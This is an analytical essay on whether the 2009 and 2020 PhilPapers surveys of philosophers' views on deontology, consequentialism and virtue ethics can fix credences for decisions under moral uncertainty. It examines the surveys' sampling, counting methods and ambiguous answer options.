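# Surveys of philosophers' ethical views as evidence for credences in moral theories

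## Moral theories, credences and the argument from surveys

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers surveys, two online polls of professional philosophers on central questions in philosophy, in 2009 and 2020. On one question, respondents chose among three families of moral theory (deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics), and no family won a majority in either year. Bourget and Chalmers published the 2009 results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014).

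Such survey results interest people who are unsure which moral theory is true and want to decide how much credence to give each one. Consulting people who study the question professionally seems a sensible way to do this, if several separate assumptions about philosophers, surveys and belief hold. Critics differ over which of these assumptions they dispute.

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure outcomes by total welfare. Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a better outcome, so an act can be wrong even if it makes the world better. Virtue ethicists judge an act by whether a person with virtues such as justice, honesty and compassion would do it.

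Suppose that someone can save ten people only by killing one innocent person who would otherwise live. A utilitarian who is sure that nothing else is at stake will kill the one, since nine more people will survive. Most deontologists will refuse, because the one has a right not to be killed. Virtue ethicists can disagree about whether justice, which counts against killing the innocent person, outweighs compassion, which counts against letting ten people die, and they have no calculation or fixed rule to settle the matter. Adherents of the other theories can also disagree among themselves. Some deontologists, for instance, treat the ban on killing as absolute, while others allow killing when enough lives are at stake.

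### Credence and moral uncertainty

Someone who finds more than one of these answers plausible is morally uncertain, which means they are unsure about basic moral principles and not only about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she has to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

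Philosophers describe uncertainty about moral theories with credences. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks that exactly one of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics is true might have credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in them, respectively.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a moral theory can be given a probability even though a theory such as utilitarianism, if true, is presumably true of necessity. They use an example from mathematics. Chance plays no part in whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7, but a person who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is, which reflects their own ignorance. That person should also be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

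This seems right, and it shows that credences in moral theories make sense, but it leaves open how anyone should arrive at them. The π case is easier because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a credence of 0.1. Nobody has a set of moral theories of which a known share turned out to be true.

### Where credences enter a decision

The credences matter because several rules for acting under moral uncertainty use them as an input. The most prominent rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, one takes its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplies by one's credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

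EC(A) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) × cⱼ(A)

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the theories, P(Tⱼ) is the credence in Tⱼ, and cⱼ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to Tⱼ. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives a numerical example. A lottery winner wants to give money away but is unsure which of two moral views is true. On an impartial view, giving to an effective malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to close relatives scores 10. On a view with special duties to family, the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in the impartial view and 0.6 in the family view. The charity's total is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Because the charity's total is higher, the winner should give to it, even though they think the family view is more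 likely to be true.

The winner needs only a rough idea of their credences here. On these figures, the relatives come out ahead only if the credence in the impartial view is below about 0.02, so wavering between 0.2 and 0.5 makes no difference to the decision.

Other cases depend more on the exact credence. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income, and that refusing is as bad as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues ask how much credence in this view would make giving the appropriate choice. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200, and compare how wrong it would be to keep the money if Singer is right with how mistaken it would be to give it away if he is not. They estimate, roughly by their own admission, that someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's conclusion should give,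 and that someone with a credence below 0.01 may spend the money on themselves. Between those figures the answer is unclear. Two people who both think Singer's view is unlikely, and who agree about everything else, could therefore have different obligations.

Rival rules depend on credences in other ways. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several using the case of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 0.3 in one that also counts the welfare of vertebrates, 0.1 in one that counts the welfare of all animals, and 0.2 in one that absolutely forbids eating pork.

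- Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the theory in which she has most credence, and orders the pork pie.
- Under My Favourite Option, she picks the dish most likely to be permissible. That is the linguine, at 0.5.
- Under expected choiceworthiness she plausibly orders the curry, because the theories that condemn the other dishes treat the matter as grave. (Newberry and Ord give no scores, so "plausibly" is as far as they can go.)
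- Under their own proposal, the moral parliament, she imagines delegates for each theory, in numbers proportional to her credences, who bargain and then vote.

If Kira moved six points of credence from the human-welfare theory to the vertebrate theory, her choice under My Favourite Theory would change from the pie to the linguine. That rule is very sensitive to small changes in credence when the leading theories have similar credences, and the three families had similar levels of support in the surveys.

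The rule of following one's favourite theory is also sensitive to how finely one divides the theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, who must choose whether to kill one person to save ten. Under her favourite theory, utilitarianism, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and splits her 0.6 evenly between them. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, at 0.4, so she must not kill, though her views about killing have not changed. Poll results for three broad families of theories would be awkward to use with this rule, because dividing the families further could change what she should do.

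Expected choiceworthiness avoids that problem but has others. It requires putting the scores from different theories on a common scale, and it is far from clear that anyone can do this. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments come with no scores at all. He also describes a problem he calls swamping, in which a theory that assigns hugely different scores to the options can dictate the decision even when the agent is almost certain that the theory is false. A survey of which theory philosophers favour can at best supply the credences, P in the formula. Respondents did not say how much they think is at stake, so the survey does not supply the scores, c, or help put them on a common scale.

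Some philosophers think that the whole exercise is misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the position of Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, on which a person's beliefs about basic moral principles have no bearing on what they ought to do. What they ought to do depends on the true principles, together with their beliefs or evidence about ordinary facts. Harman's reason is that the alternative would excuse people for ignorance of basic morality, which she thinks is no excuse. If this is right, nobody needs credences in moral theories in order to act well, and a survey that supplied them would have no practical use. The usual reply is that we do not know the true principles and cannot easily find them out, and have to decide somehow in the meantime. I find it hard to see

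 how anyone could follow the true principles except by way of their own beliefs about which ones those are.

### Why the credences need a source

All of these rules take credences as inputs rather than producing them. Newberry and Ord state that the rules they compare take the credences as given. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be at least moderately unsure about contested moral questions, but otherwise set aside the question of what credences people should have.

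They argue that we should be unsure because ethics is difficult and people are generally overconfident. Subjects who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. They also point out that equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree on many moral questions, which is close to the argument from surveys. They compare this to two people who each add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. Each should think it quite likely that the mistake is their own.

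That is a good reason not to put 0.99 on utilitarianism, but it doesn't settle whether to put 0.6 or 0.2 on it, or how to divide the rest. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of how to assign probabilities to moral theories, a commenter said that people tend to form an intuitive sense of how likely each theory is from reading, discussion and reflection, and often adjust it in light of what others believe. The commenter was not sure that people should do it this way, but for those who do, a survey at least replaces a vague impression of what others believe with a count.

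### The argument from surveys

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Philosophers' views about the three families of moral theory are distributed in a certain way.
2. The survey measures that distribution.
3. Philosophers' views are evidence of which moral theory is true.
4. That evidence should fix, or at least shift, a person's credences in the theories.

The argument needs all four, and a reason to doubt one is often no reason to doubt the others.

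Objections to the answer options bear on whether philosophers' views are distributed among the moral theories as the argument claims. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, call the three families the canonical "big three" and grant that there are other options and combined views. They kept the labels short because they thought any longer explanation would be tendentious, and they accept that many of the labels are ambiguous. If one respondent takes "virtue ethics" to be a complete theory of right action and another takes it to be the view that character matters a great deal, the total number of votes for it does not show how many people hold either view.

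Worries about who received the survey and who replied concern measurement. For their 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers chose as their target group the faculty of 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, they judge that the 47% response rate supports reasonable inferences about that group, though they acknowledge there may be some selection bias.

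A perfect census of the profession would answer those worries, but it would not show whether the third premise is true. Philosophers' views are evidence only if there is a moral truth and philosophers favour the true theory more often than they would if their views were unrelated to it. People who deny that there are moral experts reject this premise, as do people who think philosophers' moral judgements respond to the wrong things.

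The last premise has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a person's credences should match the survey results, so a theory accepted by 30% of respondents gets a credence of 0.3. On the weak version, the survey is one piece of evidence among others and should shift a person's credences to some extent. Someone who has never thought about ethics may have little other evidence, while someone who has spent years studying the arguments has a good deal. The weak version is much easier to defend but much less useful to anyone who wants to take their credences directly from the survey results.

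### What Bourget and Chalmers claim for their surveys

The people who ran the surveys do not themselves make this argument. Bourget and Chalmers consider three uses for the results, and endorse two.

One use of these surveys is as a record for future historians of philosophy, who may want to know what philosophers of this period believed.

Surveys can also check what philosophers believe about each other's views. Within any community, some views count as received wisdom, which a writer can use as a premise without defending it. Bourget and Chalmers suspect that whether a view has this status depends less on what most people believe than on what most people *think* most people believe. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction (between sentences that are true by virtue of meaning alone and sentences whose truth also depends on the world). Appealing to it would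 strengthen her article, but she leaves it out because she thinks most of her colleagues reject it. If most of them in fact accept it, she has made her article worse by her own standards for no good reason. Such mistakes seem to be common. Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict its results, and the predictions were typically quite inaccurate.

Both of these uses need only the first two premises. A historian does not care whether the philosophers of 2009 were right.

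The remaining use of the surveys, as a guide to truth, also needs the third premise. The case for it, as Bourget and Chalmers present it, is that philosophers have had years to reflect on these questions and might count as experts on them, and that in science people treat the prevalence of a view among experts as strong evidence, as with evolution or climate change. But they note that many will doubt the analogy, since there is arguably less convergence over time in philosophy than in science. "So we do not make the evidential claim here," they conclude. They took the same position after the 2020 survey, because it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth. Chalmers's page of *papers on metaphilosophy* summarises his 2015 article on why there isn't more progress in philosophy, in which the central notion is convergence to the truth on the big questions.

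Bourget and Chalmers come closer to denying the claim in their notes on the survey's design, where they write that survey votes are "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth." The analogy with science looks especially weak for normative ethics. Expert opinion on evolution impresses people because nearly all the experts agree, whereas no family of moral theories won a majority in the survey. So whichever family is true (if any is), most respondents did not pick it. This means we can't treat the typical philosopher as an authority on the question, but the survey could still provide weak evidence, because a group whose members mostly miss the truth can still favour it more often than any single alternative.

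## What the 2009 and 2020 surveys asked and found

The question about moral theory in both surveys was "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?" Respondents could say whether they accepted a theory or only leaned toward it, but they were not asked for a credence.

### The 2009 survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first survey online from 8 November to 1 December 2009. They sent it to the regular faculty of 99 departments because nobody has a complete list of the world's professional philosophers, and national philosophical associations do not usually give out their members' contact details. Of the 99, 89 were PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries that scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. Bourget and Chalmers added seven departments in continental Europe and three that do not grant PhDs, which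 they and their advisers thought similarly strong in analytic philosophy (the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments). The United States had 62 of the 99 departments and the United Kingdom had 18.

The target group had 1,972 people. Each received an email invitation and, if they had not replied, reminders after one and two weeks. In all, 931 people (47.2%) completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers gave the size of the target group as 1,974 in their first comments on the results, but the response rate rounds to 47.2% either way.

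Anyone else could also take the survey. In total, 3,226 people did, including 829 graduate students and 217 undergraduates. Bourget and Chalmers concentrate on the 931 because they had no control over who else took part.

The survey had 30 questions, which about 50 philosophers had tested over three rounds. Each respondent saw the questions, and the answers to each, in a random order. Someone who did not want to accept or lean toward a single answer could choose other responses. On the normative ethics question, these included accepting more than one theory, rejecting all of them, holding an intermediate view, being undecided, and finding the question too unclear to answer. Respondents could also skip the question or say that they did not know the issue well enough.

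In the headline results, Bourget and Chalmers combine "accept" with "lean toward" and put everything else under "other". Most of the support for the moral theories was tentative, which the combined figures don't show. Only 9.9% of respondents accepted deontology outright, while 16.0% leaned toward it. For consequentialism the figures were 9.7% and 14.0%, and for virtue ethics 5.6% and 12.6%. In total, about a quarter of respondents accepted one of the three theories and about 43% leaned toward one. Respondents were firmer on the question about God, where 61.9% accepted atheism and 11.0% leaned toward it.

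### The 2020 survey

The second survey ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020. By then Bourget and Chalmers could use PhilPeople, an online database of philosophers and philosophy departments, and they invited a much wider group than in 2009.

In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, they included all regular faculty in philosophy departments that grant bachelor's degrees and have at least four members. This covered 6,112 people, many of them in unranked departments without a PhD programme. In all other countries, they included philosophers who had published in an English-language venue, if their department had at least four such people. This added 1,573, for a total of 7,685.

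Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, about half the 2009 response rate. The wider population explains little of the fall, because the rate was only 27% (648 of 2,407) among philosophers in 100 departments that Bourget and Chalmers selected by criteria like those of 2009. The length of the questionnaire may have put people off. Everyone now faced at least 50 questions, up from 30, and 487 people initially consented but did not finish.

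The full list had 100 questions. Every respondent got the same 40 main questions, including the one on normative ethics, and ten more drawn at random from the other 60. Respondents could also answer the rest if they liked.

Bourget and Chalmers kept the question's wording but changed how people could answer it. In 2009, a philosopher who accepted both consequentialism and virtue ethics could only choose "accept more than one", and the survey did not record which ones. In 2020, the same philosopher could accept, lean toward, lean against or reject each theory separately. Respondents could also write in a view of their own.

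This allows two ways of counting. The inclusive figure for a theory is the share of respondents who support it, including those who also support another. The exclusive figure is the share who support only that theory. A philosopher who accepts both deontology and virtue ethics counts toward both inclusive figures but neither exclusive one. The choice matters a lot for normative ethics, because about 15% of respondents gave a combined answer. Only two other main questions had a larger share of combined answers.

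### The results

The table gives the share of respondents, in per cent, who accepted or leaned toward each answer.

| Survey and group | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 99 departments, exclusive | 25.9 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 32.3 |
| 2020, all respondents, inclusive | 32.1 | 30.6 | 37.0 | 18.2 |
| 2020, all respondents, exclusive | 19.7 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
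| 2020, comparable departments, exclusive | 22.5 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 38.0 |

In 2009, deontology came first, but not by much. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* give the counts behind the percentages: 241 people for deontology, 220 for consequentialism, 169 for virtue ethics and 301 for "other". Deontology led by 21 people. Even if the 931 respondents were a random sample of the target group, the margin of error on that lead would be about 3.3 percentage points, and the lead itself was only 2.3. So the survey cannot tell us which of the two theories had more support in the whole group. (Bourget and Chalmers print margins of about one point on each theory's share. These look too narrow, since the standard formula gives about two.)

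In 2020, virtue ethics came first on both the inclusive and the exclusive figures. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* put deontology second on the inclusive figures but consequentialism second on the exclusive ones, because supporters of deontology were more likely to support something else as well. About 39% of them did, compared with 30% of the supporters of consequentialism and 32% of the supporters of virtue ethics.

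The inclusive row adds up to about 118% because people with combined answers appear in it more than once. In the exclusive row, those people are counted under "other", which raises that column from 18.2% to 33.8% for the same respondents. The 33.8% is therefore not the share of philosophers who reject all three theories.

### How virtue ethics went from last to first

Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two surveys' headline figures directly, so the first two rows of the table are not good evidence that support for virtue ethics doubled in eleven years. The 2020 survey reached a much broader population and made it easier to support several answers. The 2009 percentages also include people who skipped the question or did not know the issue, while the 2020 percentages leave them out.

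The different bases matter least, since putting those people back into the 2020 figures lowers virtue ethics only from 37.0% to 36.1%. The other two differences matter a great deal. The last row of the table removes them as far as possible by covering only the departments chosen to resemble those of 2009 and counting only exclusive support. It also puts people who skipped the question back under "other". Measured this way, virtue ethics had 18.2% in 2020, the same as in 2009, and was still third.

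The other rows show where the apparent rise of 18.8 points came from. With everything else the same, support for virtue ethics rises from 18.2% in the comparable departments to 24.4% among all respondents. Leaving out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue raises it to 25.0%, and including people who also support another theory raises it to 37.0%. So 12 of the 18.8 points come from including people who support more than one theory, and about six come from the wider population.

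Virtue ethics moved from last to first mainly because philosophers from other departments joined the sample. It leads among all respondents whichever way one counts, but on exclusive figures it is still third at the comparable departments. If all 648 respondents from the comparable departments are also among the 1,785, a rough subtraction implies that about 28% of the remaining 1,137 supported virtue ethics alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 17% deontology alone. This is the reverse of the order at the comparable departments.

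The same pattern may also appear in the 2009 results. *What Do Philosophers Think* reproduces answers from all 3,226 people who took that survey, and 16.7% leaned toward virtue ethics, compared with 12.6% of the target faculty. The larger group included students and people with no philosophical affiliation, all of whom had chosen to take part, so this is weak evidence about the profession. But both groups answered in the same weeks and in the same format, so neither the passage of time nor the new format can explain the difference between them.

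It is awkward to take credences from even a single survey, because the share for virtue ethics can be 0.18, 0.25 or 0.37 depending on which respondents one includes and how one counts their answers. Either choice changes the share much more than the eleven years between the surveys did.

### Changes over time

The figures for comparable departments still need care, because the new format lowered exclusive support. Deontology fell by 3.4 points and consequentialism by 2.3, while "other" rose by 5.7. The two declines may have occurred partly because some philosophers changed their minds and partly because others used the new option to support two theories at once.

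PhilPeople deals with this by reporting a "swing" as well as the plain change. The relative strength of an answer is its percentage minus the average percentage of all the answers to that question, excluding "other". The swing is the relative strength in 2020 minus the relative strength in 2009, so if every theory loses five points, every swing is zero.

In the leading departments, the average for the three theories fell 1.9 points, from 22.6% to 20.7%. The figure for virtue ethics did not change, so its swing is +1.9. The swing is −1.5 for deontology and about −0.5 for consequentialism. These movements are small, and one could reasonably say that opinion in these departments barely changed.

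Departments hire and lose people, so a stable total could hide changes of mind among those who stayed. Bourget and Chalmers therefore also compared the answers of people from the 2009 target group who took both surveys. Among them, exclusive support for consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, and support for virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. Deontology fell from 22.8% to 20.8%, and "other" rose from 31.8% to 36.8%.

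Among people who answered both surveys, the swings were −4.0 for consequentialism and +4.4 for virtue ethics. Both are among the ten largest that Bourget and Chalmers found in this group on any question. The new format may explain part of the fall in consequentialism, if some consequentialists used it to add a second theory. It cannot easily explain the rise in virtue ethics, because it made exclusive support less likely for every theory.

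The same people's answers also changed on the trolley problem, which asks whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. The share who would turn it fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. In 2009, consequentialists had been more likely than others to say one should turn it, so the two changes are consistent.

On most questions, the net shift among people who answered both surveys was under two percentage points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as some confirmation that philosophers do not often change their views. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten consequentialists became virtue ethicists and ten virtue ethicists became consequentialists, 20 people would have changed their minds but the totals would stay the same. The net figures are therefore only a minimum for how much change occurred. For normative ethics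 even that minimum is not trivial, and we should expect some movement, since most respondents in 2009 only leaned toward their answer.

The people who answered both surveys were also more consequentialist in 2009 than respondents as a whole, at 29.4% against 23.6%. Their later shift away from consequentialism brought them closer to their colleagues, and it does not show that the whole profession moved the same way.

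The 2020 survey is the most recent one listed by PhilPapers, the research index the surveys are named after, so the latest figures are six years old. Their age is probably a smaller problem than choosing which row of the table to use, because answers from the comparable departments changed little between 2009 and 2020.

### What philosophers expected

Bourget and Chalmers collected predictions alongside the first survey in what they called a Metasurvey, which stayed open until 8 December 2009. For each question, participants estimated what percentage of the target faculty would accept or lean toward each answer, and what percentage would respond in some other way. This takes more effort than stating one's own view, and only 727 people did it, 216 of them from the target group.

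The participants consistently underestimated the share of "other" answers. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that this had more to do with how people answer surveys than with their philosophical views, so they dropped that category and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

On the rescaled figures, the 216 target faculty expected consequentialism to get 41.5%, deontology 34.4% and virtue ethics 24.1%. The actual figures were 34.9%, 38.3% and 26.8%. Normative ethics was one of four questions on which the group as a whole was wrong about which view was most popular. Consequentialism and deontology were close, so this was not a serious mistake, and the group did much worse on other questions. For instance, it expected 70.5% of those with a view on the trolley problem to favour turning the trolley, but 89.9% did.

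Averaging the guesses makes philosophers look better informed than they were, because guesses that were too high cancel out guesses that were too low. The typical individual was off by 12.0 points on consequentialism and 10.9 on deontology. Across all the questions, the average error was 14.8 points, compared with 16.7 for other professional philosophers who took part.

Across all the questions, participants underestimated support for the views they held by an average of 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4, so on average they were not exaggerating the popularity of their own views. Perhaps philosophers judge how popular a theory is by how often it comes up, in which case a theory that attracts many critics will seem to have more supporters than it does.

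An outsider's impression of what philosophers believe is unlikely to be more accurate than these guesses. Outsiders who form their impression by talking to philosophers may well overestimate how many accept consequentialism too.

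## What the three answer options leave unclear

Credences in a set of theories have to add up to 1 if exactly one of the theories is true, which means that no two can be true together and no theory outside the set can be true instead. The survey's three options meet neither condition. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the 2020 survey, write "This is correct" in *Editors' thoughts* about the common complaint that its answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

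The inclusive shares for normative ethics in 2020 add up to 99.7%, but only by coincidence. Counting some people more than once adds about 18 points to the total, and leaving out those who supported none of the theories removes about 18. Someone who used the shares as credences of 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37 could therefore miss the problem, because the total looks right.

### Respondents who supported more than one theory

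On normative ethics, 273 people, or about 15% of all respondents, supported more than one theory. The published totals also reveal which theories they combined. If everyone under "other" in the inclusive count supported none of the three, subtraction gives this breakdown of the 1,741 people who answered the question:

| Theories supported | Respondents | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology only | 343 | 19.7 |
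| Consequentialism only | 373 | 21.4 |
| Virtue ethics only | 436 | 25.0 |
| Deontology and virtue ethics | 114 | 6.5 |
| Deontology and consequentialism | 65 | 3.7 |
| Consequentialism and virtue ethics | 58 | 3.3 |
| All three | 36 | 2.1 |
| None of the three | 316 | 18.2 |

Deontology and virtue ethics are the most popular pair, which makes sense because a person can think both that some acts are off limits and that character matters a great deal. It is more surprising that 101 people supported both deontology and consequentialism (65 chose just those two and 36 chose all three), since the two theories, as usually defined, conflict over whether duties and rights limit the pursuit of better outcomes.

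Some of the 101 may be undecided. Respondents could lean toward two theories at once, and someone who finds two theories about equally likely might well do that. Others may hold a mixed theory, which gives independent weight to outcomes and to rights. Still others may think the two theories agree once each is in its best form, as Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011). On his view, the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, which is his version of Kant's test, are the same principles whose acceptance would make things go best.

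These people could all have given the same answer to the survey, but they should have very different credences. The undecided respondent should put about half of their credence in each theory. Someone with a mixed theory should put most of their credence in that theory and little in either of the pure ones. A follower of Parfit need not divide their credence between the two pure theories, because they do not regard them as rivals.

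Single answers are ambiguous too. The questionnaire asked for one answer by default, and respondents had to select "Evaluate multiple options" to rate each theory separately. Someone who likes virtue ethics as an account of character and consequentialism as an account of right action could easily have picked just one of them, especially with at least 49 other questions to answer. So the true share of philosophers who accept more than one theory is probably higher than 15%.

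### Views that fit none of the options

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, avoid harming people and do good. None of them always outranks the others. When they conflict, as when keeping a promise would mean failing to help someone, a person has to judge which matters more in the circumstances.

Respondents with the same view can be counted differently depending on how they fill in the form. Textbooks usually count Ross as a deontologist because he thought the duty to keep a promise can outweigh the duty to do good. But he also thought that producing good outcomes is a basic duty and that virtue is good in itself. One of his followers could therefore choose deontology alone, choose two or all three options, or write in "pluralism", as 31 respondents did. Choosing deontology alone would raise both its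 inclusive and exclusive figures, choosing several options would raise only their inclusive figures, and writing in "pluralism" would raise neither figure for any option.

Bourget and Chalmers found that pluralists often wrote in their view rather than choosing several answers, and concluded that the number of combined answers may somewhat understate the popularity of combined views.

Contractualists are also hard to place. T. M. Scanlon, the best known of them, holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Most contractualists would probably choose deontology, because their theory lets a person object to being sacrificed for the benefit of others. But it bases wrongness on what people can justify to each other rather than on a set of duties, so a careful contractualist might prefer to write in "contractualism". Few seem to have done so, since Bourget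 and Chalmers don't list it among the most common write-in answers. If so, an unknown share of the support for deontology is really support for contractualism.

The gap is larger for moral particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles. They think a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. For instance, the fact that an act would give someone pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but not if the pleasure is a sadist's. Only 23 respondents wrote in particularism as their answer on normative ethics. But according to PhilPeople, 33.7% of the 984 people who answered a separate question about moral principles accepted or leaned toward particularism. That is 332 people, so at least 309 of them did not write in particularism on the normative ethics question.

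Many particularists seem to have chosen virtue ethics. The correlation between support for general principles and support for virtue ethics is −0.40, which is strong by the standards of this survey. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) Virtue ethics is the natural choice for a particularist with only three options, because a virtuous person can see what a situation calls for without applying a rule. But strict particularism holds that no general account of what makes acts right or wrong is true. Some votes for virtue ethics may therefore come from people who reject the kind of theory to which the reader wants to assign a credence.

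The normative ethics question also lacked an option for error theory, the view that nothing is right or wrong. About 5% of the respondents who answered a further question accepted or leaned toward this view. On the normative ethics question, an error theorist could only reject all three theories, give another response, or choose the theory they think best describes what people mean by morality.

### Two meanings of "virtue ethics"

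Deontology and consequentialism, as usually defined, are rival accounts of which acts are right. It is less clear that virtue ethics is a rival to either. Consequentialists can have a theory of virtue. Julia Driver, for example, argues in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) that a virtue is a character trait that generally has good consequences. Someone who agrees with her could consistently support both consequentialism and "virtue ethics" if they take the second label to mean an interest in character.

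Martha Nussbaum argued in *Virtue Ethics: A Misleading Category?* (1999) that it is a mistake to present virtue ethics as a third approach alongside Kant's and the utilitarians'. Kant and leading utilitarians wrote at length about virtue, so an interest in virtue does not set a third group apart. She thought the philosophers usually called virtue ethicists all want moral philosophy to pay attention to motives, emotions and character, and to the whole course of a person's life as well as single choices, but a Kantian or a utilitarian can want this too.

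Nussbaum also found two opposing camps among these philosophers. Some mainly object to utilitarianism. They believe there are many different kinds of good, and want reason to play a larger role in choosing aims and shaping emotions. Others mainly object to Kant, and want reason to play a smaller role and desire and feeling a larger one. Nussbaum advised dropping the category of virtue ethics and describing people's positions directly. If she is right, the total vote for virtue ethics combines opposing views rather than measuring support for a single theory.

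Rosalind Hursthouse gave the best-known defence of virtue ethics as a distinct theory in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Like its rivals, her theory states when an act is right. An act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, and a virtue is a character trait that human beings need in order to live well. A utilitarian can also praise honesty, but will explain its value by its effects on welfare, while a deontologist will explain it by a duty not to deceive. Hursthouse instead uses the virtues to explain which acts are right.

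Critics complained that this does not tell anyone what to do. Hursthouse answered that every virtue provides an instruction (do what is honest) and every vice a prohibition (do not do what is cruel). These rules can conflict, but so can Ross's duties, and few people conclude from this that Ross had no theory of right action.

Hursthouse's reply works against the claim that "virtue ethics" names no distinct theory, but it cannot show that respondents had such a theory in mind when they saw the undefined term. Of the 644 people who supported virtue ethics, 208 also supported another theory. Unless they were undecided, they probably meant something weaker than Hursthouse does, since a person cannot consistently hold both that virtue is what fundamentally makes acts right and that good outcomes are. The other 436 could have meant either the weaker view or Hursthouse's. The exclusive figure of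 25.0% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on support for virtue ethics as a full rival to the other two theories, and actual support could be well below it.

### Different verdicts under one label

Overlap between two theories makes no practical difference if they give every option the same score, because an option's expected choiceworthiness then does not depend on how someone divides their credence between them. But when a single label covers theories that give opposite scores, the grouping matters a great deal, since the label has no single score to put into the formula.

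Each of the three labels covers theories that disagree about which acts are right. For example, people with any of the following views could choose "consequentialism". Classical utilitarians, such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Rule consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and these rules probably forbid killing an innocent person even in some cases where the killing would save more lives. Some other consequentialists rank outcomes differently for different people. They can say that Anna should regard an outcome in which she commits one murder as worse than an outcome in which strangers commit two, which allows them to forbid nearly everything that deontologists forbid.

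Support for consequentialism is therefore not support for classical utilitarianism, which also includes hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Of the 967 people who answered the survey's question about well-being, 12.7% accepted or leaned toward hedonism or a similar view on which only experiences matter, while 53.2% preferred an "objective list", on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them.

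Even if all the hedonists were consequentialists, support for classical utilitarianism would be less than half of the 30.6% support for consequentialism. It would probably be lower than that, since some hedonists presumably reject consequentialism. A reader who gives classical utilitarianism a credence of 0.3 because about 30% of philosophers are consequentialists is therefore using a figure more than twice the theory's actual support.

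Deontologists disagree just as sharply. Kant argued that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The more popular answer, which follows from Ross's theory, is that the duty to protect the victim outweighs the duty to tell the truth.

Virtue ethicists who agree about which traits are virtues can still disagree about which acts are right. Suppose a prosecutor brings a well-founded case against a guilty man purely out of malice. Michael Slote has defended a form of virtue ethics on which the rightness of an act depends on its motive, so on his view the prosecutor acts wrongly. On Hursthouse's test, bringing the case is right because a virtuous prosecutor would also bring it, though the prosecutor is still a worse person for doing it out of malice.

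The survey doesn't show how to divide a credence in consequentialism among its different versions, and the division can have a large effect on a decision. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in consequentialism and must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. If all of that credence is in classical utilitarianism, their credence that consequentialist reasons require the killing is 0.3. If two thirds of it is in a rule consequentialism that forbids such killings and the rest is in classical utilitarianism, the figure is only 0.1.

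### How the labels compare with answers about cases

Besides the trolley problem, the 2020 survey asked about the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Of the respondents, 63.4% thought one ought to switch the trolley to the side track, but only 22.0% thought one ought to push the man.

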